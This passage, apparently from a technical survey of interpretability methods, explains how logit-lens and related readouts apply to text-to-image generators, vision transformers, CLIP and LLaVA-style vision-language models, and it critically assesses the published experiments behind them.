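Q and K hold the queries and keys of all text tokens and image patches, d is the dimension of a key vector, and A holds the attention weights. Every text token can also attend to the image, so after a few blocks the vector for "dolphin" may contain information about the half-finished dolphin in the picture.

FLUX.1 uses joint attention throughout. *ReFlex* (2025) counts 19 double-stream blocks, which have separate weights for text and image, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both. After the last block, the model discards the text tokens and decodes only the image, so the last block is the wrong place to apply a lens to find the text's "finished" form.

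In these models, the text encoder's output still passes to a separate image generator, so one can generate an image by feeding FLUX.1 the states from T5's layer 8. But the image generator is then an even less passive head than in Stable Diffusion 2.1, because the text tokens pass through 57 more blocks, which might perform some of the computation of the skipped encoder layers. If layer 8 gave a correct image of "a yellow dolphin", T5 might have joined the colour to the animal by that layer, or FLUX.1 might have done so itself.

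*Padding Tone* gives evidence that FLUX adds content to the text positions. Toker, Galil and colleagues ran the full prompt and the padding-only prompt side by side, and swapped states between the two runs before every attention block at every denoising step. Images generated from the prompt's padding had a CLIP score of 0.22, compared with 0.10 for clean pads and 0.33 for the full prompt. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding produced a cosy style but not the scene. The padding has almost no content when it reaches the generator and gains it during denoising. The researchers draw the same conclusion about Stable Diffusion 3, though their figures are for FLUX.

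If the researchers handled FLUX's pooled vector the same way in both experiments, it probably supplied little of this content. Otherwise it should also have improved the padding-only pictures in the first experiment, but those scored almost as low as pictures from clean pads.

### A lens inside the generator

Because the text states keep changing, a lens can also cut at a second place. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) built T2I Lens to do this in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*. They used FLUX.2, which can edit a reference picture according to an instruction. In one example, the reference shows a parking garage and the instruction is to add a traffic cone.

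They ran this edit and saved the text states after the eighth double-stream block. Then they started a new generation with an empty prompt and no reference picture, and replaced the raw text embeddings with the saved states. They used the same states at each of FLUX.2's four denoising steps. The new picture showed a traffic cone in a parking garage. The instruction didn't mention a garage, so that information must have reached the text tokens from the reference picture.

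They repeated this on 2,875 edits, with Claude Opus 4.7 judging the pictures. To test whether FLUX.2 uses this content, they also blocked attention to the reference picture and copied text states from one edit into another that had a different reference.

| Property of the reference | Visible through the lens | Lost when text tokens can't attend to the reference | Lost when the new image can't attend to the reference | Transferred with copied text states |
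|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 86.2% | 13.4% | 92.0% |
| Style | 91.8% | 97.3% | 16.4% | 87.6% |
| A person's identity | 0% | 45.6% | 76.7% | 0.7% |

The lens and the causal tests agree for colour and style. FLUX.2 first writes these properties into the text tokens and then reads them from those tokens. Nearly all of this content is in the padding. Copying only the padding states transferred colour in 85.0% of cases, compared with 0.4% when only the states of the instruction's words were copied. Using clean pads in this lens would therefore be a mistake, although they are harmless at the output of a frozen encoder.

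Ge and colleagues conclude that a person's identity bypasses the text tokens. This is probably mostly right, but blocking the text route still destroyed the identity in almost half the cases. Ordinary edits may sometimes lose a face too, which would explain some of these cases.

T2I Lens depends heavily on the shared-coordinates assumption because it inserts states from the middle of the generator at its beginning. With states from later blocks, the garage disappears and a church turns into a vaguer building. This could mean that the text tokens lose the content or that their format drifts away from that of raw embeddings. The results for colour suggest drift. With the standard procedure, states from the tenth single-stream block gave only a faint tinge of the reference's colour. The colour became clear when the researchers inserted the states at the block they came from and used a single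 denoising step, though the change in the number of steps may also have contributed.

Another experiment helps to settle which block to read. The researchers stopped the image from attending to the reference at all, and removed the reference after a chosen block. In their examples, style survived once the removal came after the eighth double-stream block, and colour once it came after the tenth single-stream block. They had chosen the same blocks with the lens, and this test doesn't depend on the format of the states.

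### Which layer of a language model describes the prompt best

Many recent generators use an ordinary language model as their text encoder. The last layer of such a model may be a poor choice. Wang and colleagues got better pictures from layer 15 of Mistral 7B than from its last layer (see the previous section).

They got better results still by combining layers. *GRAN-TED* (2025) writes the method as

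c = (1/N) Σ LayerNorm(h_i)

where h_i is the state after layer i, N is the number of layers and c is what the generator receives. With Mistral, this average scored 0.769, compared with 0.725 for layer 15 and 0.675 for the last layer. Without the normalisation, layers with large values dominate the average, and the score was 0.731. The gain was largest for prompts that require telling similar things apart, such as a gorilla and a mechanical monkey, where the score rose from 0.526 to 0.706. With a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned to produce text embeddings, averaging the normalised layers raised the overall score from 0.737 to 0.789.

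Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Routing*, compared more ways of combining layers. They trained 24-block generators that differed only in how they mixed the layers of the text encoder, Qwen3-VL-4B. The scores below use Wang and colleagues' prompts, but a different judge model and a scale of 0 to 100.

| What the generator receives | All prompts | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last layer | 74.96 | 64.60 |
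| Equal average of all normalised layers | 76.82 | 69.12 |
| One learned mix for all blocks | 76.31 | 68.32 |
| A separate learned mix for each block | 79.07 | 74.57 |

The learned mixes gave almost no weight to the first and last layers. But a low weight doesn't prove that a layer lacks information, because neighbouring layers hold similar states, and the mixes often gave one layer a large weight and the layers beside it almost none.

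*Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) reports that combining layers also helps with a multilingual CLIP text encoder, which doesn't predict the next token. Averaging the first, 22nd and last layers gave a Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better) of 26.03, compared with 31.23 for the last layer alone. This doesn't show that any single earlier layer is better than the last. Averaging hardly helped T5, so its last layer remains a sensible endpoint for a lens.

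When the text encoder is a language model, we should therefore expect a middle layer to produce a better picture than the last layer on most prompts. Such a result doesn't indicate that something went wrong with that particular prompt.

If the generator was trained on an average, there is no single layer to replace. Feeding it one normalised layer changes the size of the vectors as well as their content. If each of N normalised vectors has length 1 and any two have a cosine similarity of s, their average has length

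√(1/N + (1 − 1/N)s)

For 33 layers and s = 0.5, this is about 0.72. A single layer's vector would be about 40% longer than the vectors the generator was trained on, which would distort the generator's attention weights. A lens could rescale the vector, or average only the layers up to layer l and rescale the result.

The second option instead shows what the generator can draw from everything the encoder has computed up to layer l. Its advantage is that the final readout is the model's ordinary picture. For a generator with a separate mix for each block, the equivalent would be to drop all layers after l from every mix and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. Nobody appears to have tried either version.

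## Reading image encoders through class labels, text and generated pictures

Most image encoders are vision transformers (ViTs), which work much like language models. A ViT keeps one vector per image patch, plus an extra vector, the class token, that builds up a summary of the whole image. Most ViTs output only this summary.

A classifier compares the summary with a fixed list of labels. CLIP places it in the same space as caption vectors. Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator, can draw a picture from it. Researchers have used all three as the last step of a lens.

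### Applying the classifier to every patch

ImageNet is a large photo collection, and classifiers trained on its standard version choose among 1,000 labels. The last step of such a classifier is

p = softmax(E · x)

where x is the class token's final state and E is a matrix with one row per label. E does the job of W_U in a language model, so applying it to the class token at an earlier layer gives an ordinary logit lens. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this to find the layer where the right label first comes out on top.

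Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, also applied E to the patches. The patch vectors have the right length, but training applied E only to the class token, so the trained-position assumption fails. Even so, in the last layer of a ViT with patches of 32 by 32 pixels (ViT-B/32), the correct label ranked first for 60.7% of patches, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. In a deeper model with smaller patches, it ranked first for 72.6%.

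Patches on the object reached the right label earlier and more often than patches on the background. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a 2024 post by Joseph and Neel Nanda, describes the resulting map as an emergent segmentation of the image. In a photo of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat's patches got the label "cat" and the toilet's patches got "toilet".

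Patches match objects less closely than that example suggests. In ViT-B/32, the right label ranked first for 71.9% of object patches, but also for 56.2% of background patches. When Vilas and colleagues removed all the object patches from the input, 38.7% of the background patches still gave the object's label. The row of E for an animal evidently also responds to the places where people photograph that animal. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) describes how ViTs also reuse some patches with redundant content to store information about the whole picture.

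Patches get their labels from each other. When Vilas and colleagues stopped patches from attending to other patches, the share with the right label fell from 60.7% to 0.12%, which is about chance. Stopping them from attending to the class token made no difference, so they weren't copying the summary. (The first result may overstate the point a little, since a network that has never run without attention between patches may fail for other reasons too.)

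The main limit of this lens is that it can only return labels from a fixed list, so it can't return "child", "striped" or "left of the table" if they aren't on it. Joseph's classifier labelled patches showing children as "abaya", a type of robe, because it had to choose one of its 1,000 labels.

### Classifiers whose patches give the wrong answer

Training doesn't require a patch's representation to resemble its label. For example, a patch of an elephant might have a score of −2 for "elephant", while the last attention layer multiplies whatever it copies to the class token by −1. The class token then receives +2, and the classifier answers correctly, but a lens on the patch itself would suggest that it doesn't show an elephant.

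Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, showed that real models do end up this way. For each picture, they checked whether the correct label scored higher on the object's patches than on the background. In 19 of 25 classifiers, the label scored higher on the object in more than two thirds of pictures, and in a standard ViT-B/16 it did so in 98.4%. In four classifiers the pattern was reversed. One of them, DeiT-S/16, scored the object higher in only 1.4% of pictures, although it classified 90.6% of the pictures correctly. The remaining two models showed no clear pattern.

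They also proved that a one-layer toy model can compute the best possible classification with weights that make its patch map correct, reversed or uninformative. The outputs are identical in all three cases, so training does not favor any of them. In experiments with artificial images, the same data and settings could produce a correct or a reversed map, depending on the random starting point.

Vilas and colleagues studied standard ViTs from families in which the map usually works. Their result is therefore sound for those models, but it needs to be checked on any new model. A few hundred pictures with outlined objects would probably be enough for that check.

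### Direct and indirect contributions

The elephant example shows that what a state looks like by itself can differ from what it contributes to the output. Separating two routes by which a layer can affect the output helps to measure contributions.

In a simple example, the state of a two-layer network is a single number, the score for "dog". The score starts at 1, and layer 1 adds 2. Layer 2 receives 3 and adds half of that, so the output is 4.5. Without layer 1, layer 2 would receive 1 and add 0.5, for an output of 1.5. Layer 1 therefore accounts for 3 points of the output. Two are its direct contribution, which the residual stream carries unchanged to the output. The other is its indirect contribution, because layer 1 causes layer 2 to add 1.5 instead of 0.5.

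Indirect contributions can also be negative. If layer 2 instead raises any score to 4, layer 1 still contributes 2 directly but −2 indirectly, so removing layer 1 leaves the output at 4. Trained networks often do something similar, which researchers call self-repair.

The logit lens adds up direct contributions. Its readout after layer 1 is 3, the starting value plus layer 1's contribution. One can also read each contribution separately.

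### Describing CLIP's attention heads in words

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this for CLIP. Its image encoder ends with a matrix P that maps the class token into the space of caption vectors. Because the class token's final state is a sum, so is CLIP's image vector:

image vector = P z_0 + Σ P a_l + Σ P f_l

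Here z_0 is the class token's starting vector, and a_l and f_l are the vectors that attention and the MLP add to it in layer l. The final normalisation amounts to a fixed rescaling and shift for any given picture, so the output can still be written as a sum of contributions from these terms. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, so a_l splits further into one vector per head, and each of those into one vector per patch.

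All these pieces lie in the same space as caption embeddings, and CLIP's text encoder can produce a vector for any phrase, so each new phrase in effect adds a row to the unembedding matrix. The trained-position assumption also holds, because every piece is part of the class token's final state.

To find out which pieces matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their average over many pictures. Doing this to all the MLPs in a 24-layer CLIP model lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. The early attention layers also mattered little. Nearly all the direct contributions came from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total.

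An algorithm called TextSpan then describes each attention head:

1. It collects the attention head's contribution to the image vector for many pictures.
2. It compares these contributions with 3,498 descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT, such as "An image with dogs".
3. It picks the description whose match with the contributions varies most from picture to picture.
4. It removes that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats the search.

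Some attention heads had descriptions with a consistent theme. Those for one head in layer 22 included "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", while those for one in layer 23 included "Image with six subjects" and "Image with four people". Other heads had descriptions of colours, textures or places, but many had no clear theme. The algorithm always returns the best description in its pool, even if none of them fits, so a single plausible phrase is weak evidence of what a head does.

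A test on the Waterbirds dataset is more convincing. It contains pictures of water birds and land birds in front of matching or mismatched backgrounds, and CLIP often relies on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, picked out the attention heads that seemed to deal with places, and removed their direct contributions. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random attention heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. In a larger CLIP model the gain was much smaller, from 37.2% to 43.3%. (*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses the same decomposition to look for sources of demographic bias.)

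The patch-by-patch contributions also produce good object maps, with 75.2% of pixels correct, compared with 70.3% for the best of the other methods tested. Gandelsman and colleagues measured what attention copies from each patch to the class token. Schaffer and colleagues instead applied P to the patch states themselves, and found reversed maps in all 26 CLIP-type encoders they examined. In the elephant example, Schaffer's method gives −2 and Gandelsman's gives +2. A sign change of this kind would explain the apparent contradiction between their results.

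A phrase can express far more than a class label, but it is less certain to be the right description. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) described the components of a classifier, DeiT-B/16, by running TextSpan with the classifier's own label vectors. They then trained maps from the components into CLIP's space and ran TextSpan again with CLIP's vectors for the same labels. On average, the two runs shared fewer than two of their top ten labels. The true agreement is probably higher, because near misses counted as failures and the learned maps are imperfect. Still, a component's description depends a good deal on which model supplies the label vectors.

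TextSpan's other weakness is that it describes only direct contributions. An MLP that contributes almost nothing directly can still affect the output a great deal through later layers. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) followed one indirect route, from an MLP's neurons through later attention heads to the output. In a 12-layer CLIP model, replacing what layer 9's neurons sent along this route with averages cut ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' outputs themselves, so that all later layers could respond, cut it only to 52.3%, apparently because of self-repair.

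### Drawing what an attention head contributes

Pictures can show a particular curve, texture or arrangement for which no label or phrase exists. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues applied Diffusion Lens, which generates pictures from an encoder's intermediate states, to Kandinsky 2.2's image encoder, CLIP ViT-bigG/14. The encoder has 48 layers, with 16 attention heads per layer. Pictures generated from its residual stream began to resemble the input at around layer 30.

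When the generator received the output of a single attention head instead, most of the pictures looked alike and bore little relation to the input. This is probably because the generator was trained on complete sums of everything the encoder adds, and one head's output is a single small term of such a sum. The state after layer 30 contains everything added so far and increasingly resembles a complete sum. The final normalisation enlarges the head's output to the usual size, but the other terms are still missing, so the result probably points in a direction that rarely or never occurred in the generator's training.

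Letting the rest of the encoder run would supply the missing terms, but the later layers would respond to the attention head, and the picture would mix its direct and indirect contributions. The Diffusion Steering Lens avoids both problems:

1. Run the encoder on the real picture and save the attention head's output, x.
2. Run it on random noise and save the same attention head's output, x*, along with the outputs of all later attention heads and MLPs.
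3. In the noise run, replace x* with x* + 100(x − x*).
4. Hold all later attention heads and MLPs at their saved noise values, so that none of them can respond to the change.
5. Give the encoder's final output to the generator.

If F* is the final state of the ordinary noise run, the new final state is

F* + 100(x − x*)

In the two-layer example, step 4 would fix layer 2's addition at its value from the noise run, whatever layer 1 did. The factor of 100 makes one small term visible among hundreds. Factors above 10 gave stable pictures, while low factors gave noisy ones.

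If the second term in the formula is much larger than F*, the normalisation leaves little besides the direction of x − x*. The picture then shows what an attention head contributes but not how much, so an unimportant head can look as vivid as an important one. Most of the improvement over Diffusion Lens would also come from subtracting x*, the part of the output that is there even for noise. One could test this by giving x − x* to the ordinary Diffusion Lens.

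Takatsuki and colleagues checked the pictures with two interventions, using eight ImageNet photos. They first removed attention heads one at a time and measured how much the encoder's output changed. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the output more, though removing some of them changed it very little, which the researchers attribute to self-repair. With Diffusion Lens, the link between a head's picture and its effect was weaker. This test is partly circular because they measured the changes in CLIP's own space, where a contribution that points towards the output will both produce a picture resembling the input and change the output when removed.

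In the second test, the researchers pasted an object, such as a flower, over each photo. They then asked LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, whether each attention head's picture clearly showed a flower, and removed the heads for which it answered yes, starting from the last layer. This moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photo. The improvement was nearly as large as when they chose heads by measuring the effect of each removal. It was larger than when they chose heads at random, but they drew those only from heads with a "no" answer, which makes this a fairly easy baseline to beat. The results were similar for a clock, a car, a Santa and a fence.

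These tests are evidence that the pictures can indicate which object an attention head helps to represent. They don't verify the finer detail, which is the main reason to prefer a picture over a phrase. As with Diffusion Lens, the generator may have added that detail, and Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong push may also alter the content.

The method also needs a generator that accepts the encoder's output, and researchers have to train one if none exists. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained a diffusion model to draw pictures from an encoder's full grid of features, which preserves the positions of things. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) uses the quality of such reconstructions to measure how much visual detail an encoder keeps. It also shows that certain rotations of the features shift the colours of the reconstructed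 picture, which a list of labels or a pool of phrases would probably not reveal.

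## The logit lens on the image tokens of LLaVA

The lenses in the previous section used words from class labels or captions. LLaVA 1.5 passes its image patch representations into a language model, so the plain logit lens can decode each one into words. The words are sensible for many patches, although the model isn't trained to produce them.

### From patch to image token

CLIP's image encoder and the adapter turn a picture into 576 image tokens, one for each patch in a 24-by-24 grid. In the encoder, every patch can attend to every other, so each token can already contain information from anywhere in the picture. In the language model, Vicuna, each position can attend only to earlier ones. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) points out that image tokens that come before the question therefore can't contain anything from it, so a readout of "dog" at one of these patches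 can't come from a question about dogs.

LLaVA is trained first on captioned pictures and then on instructions with answers. In both stages, the loss covers only the text that the model should write, so the trained-position assumption fails at the image tokens. Training can still shape an image token's state, but only because later text positions attend to it, and they do so through key and value matrices, never through W_U. No attention follows the last layer, so a lens applied there to the image tokens decodes states that have no effect on the answer.

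### Words on patches

Neo and colleagues ran the logit lens on 170 COCO photos, each with an object about half as wide and a third as high as the picture. They measured the share of the object's patches whose top token was its class name. At the best layer for each photo, this share averaged 23.7%. The best layer averaged 25.7 out of 33. The paper gives Vicuna 13B as the language model, but 33 layers fit the 7B version, which has 32 layers plus the embeddings. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the share averaged 6.5% on 253 photos, and the best layer averaged 25.1 out of 29.

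Choosing the best layer separately for each photo raises these figures. Suppose one photo scores 30% at layer 24 and 10% at layer 27, and another does the opposite. Picking the best layer for each photo gives an average of 30%, but using the same layer for both gives 20%. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone using the lens on a new photo, because they have to pick a layer without knowing the right answer. Veikherman and colleagues found that the best layer depends on the model and the attribute.

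Counting only exact class names has the opposite effect, because it misses many good readouts. On a patterned sweater, the lens returned "swe", "diam" (probably for "diamond") and "cross". On a child's face, it returned "look" and "gaz", but only "person" would have counted as correct. On a photo of a switch, it returned the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean.

Neo and colleagues don't report how often a class name appears on patches outside the object. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide a partial control in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. At each patch in LLaVA, they compared the probability of the label for that part of the picture with the probability of a randomly chosen label. The correct label was much more probable, and the random one stayed near zero, so the lens doesn't simply favour the names of common objects. But a random label usually names something that isn't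 in the picture, so the comparison doesn't show that "dog" appears only on the dog's patches. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes maps of LLaVA 1.5's readouts across whole images, in which many words match their part of the picture, with meaningless tokens in between.

Wu and colleagues also used single-colour pictures. In the middle layers, the right colour word was the top token at up to 20% of the patches or slightly more. This test is weaker than it looks because it used only four pictures and the prompt put the question "What is the color in the image?" before the image, so the image tokens could attend to the word "color".

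*Reading Images Like Texts* combines the token maps with the idea behind DecoderLens. It stops CLIP's encoder at an early layer, passes the patch vectors through the rest of LLaVA, and examines the resulting map. Attributes appear in the first half of the encoder, and the exact kind of object becomes clear in the second half. As with DecoderLens, this order may partly reflect which layers' vectors the rest of the model can use.

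### Replacing image tokens with an average

LLaVA may not use a patch even when the logit lens can decode it into a meaningful word. To test which patches the model uses, Neo and colleagues replaced the adapter's output for selected patches with an average image token, computed from 50,000 ImageNet pictures, and checked whether LLaVA could still identify an object.

For two of the three tasks, they chose photos with a single small object that LLaVA could identify until they covered it with noise. This excludes photos where LLaVA could infer the object from its surroundings. It also guarantees that some of the 576 image tokens carry the information needed to identify the object, but these may not be the tokens at the object's position, since CLIP's attention could have spread the information across the image.

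The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong. In the first task, the model described the picture. In the second, it said whether the object was there. In the third, it completed the answer to a question such as "What is on the bed?".

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
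| Object and adjacent patches | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Chosen by gradients | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 250 | 24.4% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |

Replacing about 13 object tokens did more damage than replacing 250 random ones, over 40% of the image. So CLIP keeps most of the information about an object in the tokens at the object's location, although some of it spreads to adjacent patches. The tokens picked by the gradient method, which estimates how much each token contributes to the answer "Yes", were less important than the tokens in the object's area.

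The comparison with the gradient method is based on little data. The filters left 4,318 photos, but every LLaVA 1.5 percentage for the first two tasks is a multiple of 1/39 or 1/41, so those results seem to come from about 40 photos. If so, the gap between 71.8% and 48.7% is only about two standard errors. The gap is larger on the open questions, which used around 90 photos, and for a second model, LLaVA-Phi. The gap between object tokens and random tokens is clear.

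The last row of the table tests a rival idea about where the information is. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that large image encoders produce abnormally long vectors for a few patches, often in empty parts of the background. A classifier given only one of these vectors recognises the whole picture much better than one given the vector of an ordinary patch, but the long vectors have lost detail about their own patch. The paper suggests that the network reuses these patches as registers, which store information about the whole picture, and proposes training the encoder with a few extra tokens for this purpose. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons and adds the extra tokens without retraining.

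It isn't settled what these patches contain. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) links the long patch vectors mostly to structure and texture. In encoders trained with extra tokens, it finds high-level concepts mainly in those tokens.

Replacing the register tokens had almost no effect on LLaVA, though it should have severely hurt its performance if the model drew mainly on such a store. However, the replacement covered only three tokens on average, and replacing the five tokens with the highest gradient scores did about as little damage (2.6%, 0% and 6.7%). The result shows that LLaVA can identify a small object without its register tokens. A question about the whole scene, such as whether it is indoors, would better test whether the model uses them at all.

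### Which layers read the object

Neo and colleagues then looked for the layers where the information leaves the image tokens. They used attention knockout to stop the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins, from attending to selected image tokens in a range of layers. The table gives the remaining performance on the open questions, with 1 meaning no loss.

| Tokens that the last position can't read | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
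|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and adjacent patches | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other image tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last position seems to receive general context in the early layers and information about the object in the middle and later layers. The test used about 100 photos, so differences of a few points mean little. When the last position's attention to the object was blocked in every layer, two thirds of the performance remained, so the information must also reach it by another route. The most likely route is through the words of the question, which can attend to the image and pass information to the last position. Another suggested route, a summary the model collects in the bottom row of patches, seems to play no part, since blocking attention to that row had no effect.

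Blocking layers 15 to 24 caused the largest loss, whereas the class names were clearest around layer 26. If the two sets of photos are comparable, the model has taken much of the information from the patches before the class names are clearest. Attention may therefore be able to use the information in a form that the unembedding matrix can't yet decode.

The lens also returns words that the model doesn't seem to use. In a photo of a bunch of apples, number words appeared on background patches, as if the model had counted the apples. Replacing these tokens with the average token didn't change the model's description of the picture, but the lens still returned the numbers at those positions. The average token contains nothing about this photo, so the language model must have added the numbers, either by copying from other image tokens or through a general tendency unrelated to the apples. Neo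 and colleagues suspect the numbers are a by-product of the language model's processing. Changing the number of apples would show whether the words are a count.

The passive-head assumption isn't at fault here, since the number really is in the state, but the model seems to make no use of it. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that unused information is behind most of LLaVA's mistakes about colours, materials and shapes. In 84% of these errors, a probe built on the logit lens found both the object and its correct attribute in the image tokens. (The same kind of readout can help detect objects that a model has made up.)

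### Why image tokens come to resemble words

Wu and colleagues explain the readouts with a "semantic hub", a shared space in the middle layers into which a language model maps every kind of input. They propose that the model does this because it can then reuse the same computations for all of them, and that representations in this space lie close to words in the dominant language of the training data, usually English. When Llama 3 processes Chinese text, for example, the logit lens ranks the English translation of the next word above the Chinese word from layer 17 until layer 31. The Chinese and Korean readouts in LLaVA do not fit this explanation well.

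Wu and colleagues showed that a picture's states are more similar to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. They also ran a causal test on Chameleon, a model that takes both images and text. They gave it a picture with two colours and replaced the states of one colour's patches with a vector built by subtracting the old colour word's unembedding row from the new one's. Then they asked which two colours the picture contained. At the best layer, the model named the new colour and the unchanged one in over 80% of 48 cases. Repeating the inserted word wouldn't have been enough, because the model had to get both colours right.

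This is good evidence that a language model can use word directions at image positions, but not that Chameleon normally puts them there. In the comparison with random labels, Chameleon's patches favoured the correct label at only one middle layer, and the difference was not significant.

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, give an explanation that relies more on the architecture. They studied frozen language models of up to 7 billion parameters, with adapters trained to feed them images, video or sound. Image and text tokens remained far apart in the residual stream, with a cosine similarity of about 0.15 in a variant of LLaVA 1.5. But the updates that the layers added to the two kinds of token were much more alike, with a similarity of up to 0.58 after self-attention. Each layer adds a small update in the directions it learned from text, and these updates gradually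 move the image tokens towards the text tokens.

A toy example shows how an image token can be readable yet very different from text. Suppose each state has three numbers, and the first only marks the vector as part of an image. The unembedding row for "dog" is (0, 1, 0) and the row for "cat" is (0, 0, 1). The text state (0, 2, 0) and the image state (10, 2, 0) have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, but both score 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". Normalisation would shrink the image token's scores without changing their order.

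In real models, the part that all image tokens share probably isn't so neutral. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that patches in late layers often decode to a comma, "a" or "in". After a component common to text was removed, the same patches decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". A shared component that favours commas would lower the right word's rank on every patch, which may be one reason exact-match scores are so low.

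Neither account needs a training target at image positions. The text positions read image tokens with attention matrices that the language model learned on text, so image tokens that resemble text are easier to read. The loss on the answer therefore rewards the resemblance indirectly. This fits Shukor and Cord's finding that image and text tokens became more similar as the adapter trained.

Later experiments used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into a few active features out of many thousands, each with a short description of what it responds to. This avoids the unembedding matrix, which is a poor guide to early layers. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected CLIP to Gemma 2 2B through a single linear layer and kept both models frozen. From around layer 18 of 26, autoencoders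 trained only on text could reconstruct the image tokens well, and the descriptions of the active features matched the picture. Adapting the language model to images is therefore not necessary for the effect. (*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar overlap between images and text in LLaVA 1.5, from an exploratory test.)

But the effect isn't universal. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with more models and found the late match in Gemma but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Both are transformers with a residual stream, so the architecture alone can't explain the difference. The Llama model worked without the match, but it improved on most benchmarks when the researchers added a penalty that forced the image tokens to fit the text features.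 The logit lens also works much better on some models than on others. Krojer and colleagues judged 60% to 80% of late-layer image tokens readable in models built on the language model OLMo, but far fewer in some models built on Llama 3 and Qwen2.

Kravets and colleagues also took the text features that responded most strongly to each picture and checked whether the most active patch lay on the object. With Gemma 2 2B and CLIP, it did only 20% of the time, compared with 93% when another image encoder, DINOv2, replaced CLIP. This doesn't contradict the replacement experiments, because a "cat" feature can be most active on a background patch while the cat's own patches still carry most of the information the model needs.

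### Video tokens

Video models use the same design, but they sample frames from the video, turn each into image tokens and place these in order before the question. *CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeated Neo's experiments on such models, using questions about everyday actions that the models had answered correctly.

In the video-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT, information about an object also appears to stay in the tokens at the object's location. Replacing these tokens (354 on average) with an average token cut accuracy on open questions from 100% to 17.3%, while replacing 900 random tokens cut it only to 89.3%. In a 34-billion-parameter version trained on images, however, replacing just 100 random tokens lowered accuracy by about 46 points, so the larger models don't clearly confirm that object information stays in place.

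Zhang and colleagues then filled the object's positions with the embedding of its name, such as "towel". Accuracy recovered from 17.3% to 82.9%, while a wrong name lowered it. The language model can evidently work with a word in place of a patch. But the model only had to complete "The object is", and the input now contained the answer hundreds of times, so it could have copied the word without treating it as part of the scene. The two-colour test on Chameleon is less vulnerable to this shortcut.

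As on photos, the share of object tokens that the logit lens decoded to the right word stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers and then levelled off.

Zhang and colleagues' knockout results look different from Neo's. Stopping the last position from reading the object in all layers reduced accuracy by about 30 points, whereas blocking everything except the object reduced it by 97 to 99 points. They conclude that the model needs the wider context before it can use the object. But they describe the blocked set as all tokens except the object. If that includes the words of the question, we would expect the model to fail almost completely.

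The lens can also track one grid position across video frames. In a video of a person standing up, the readout was still "sitting" after the movement had begun, and changed to "standing" only gradually. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models describe each frame separately and don't represent the change itself. The delay could also come from attention, since tokens in a later frame can attend to those in earlier frames and may carry "sitting" forward.

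They also played the frames in reverse. Two versions of LLaVA-OneVision then kept only about 54% of their correct answers, and Qwen2.5-VL kept 79%. Shuffling the frames did less harm: the LLaVA-OneVision models kept 79% to 82%, and Qwen2.5-VL kept 89%. A model that ignored frame order would have lost nothing, so these models use it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models give more weight to the latest frames. That would explain why reversal does more harm than shuffling, since it always puts the beginning last. However, the scoring still counted the original answer as correct. If a person stands up in the original video, they sit down in the reversed one, so a model that followed the order perfectly would change its answer and be marked wrong.

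## Detecting and removing hallucinated objects

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. In *GLSim*, Park and Li (2025) give the example of a birthday party photo whose caption mentions a dining table that isn't there. The logit lens turns many image tokens into object names, so a simple way to check such a caption is to see whether any image token returns "table".

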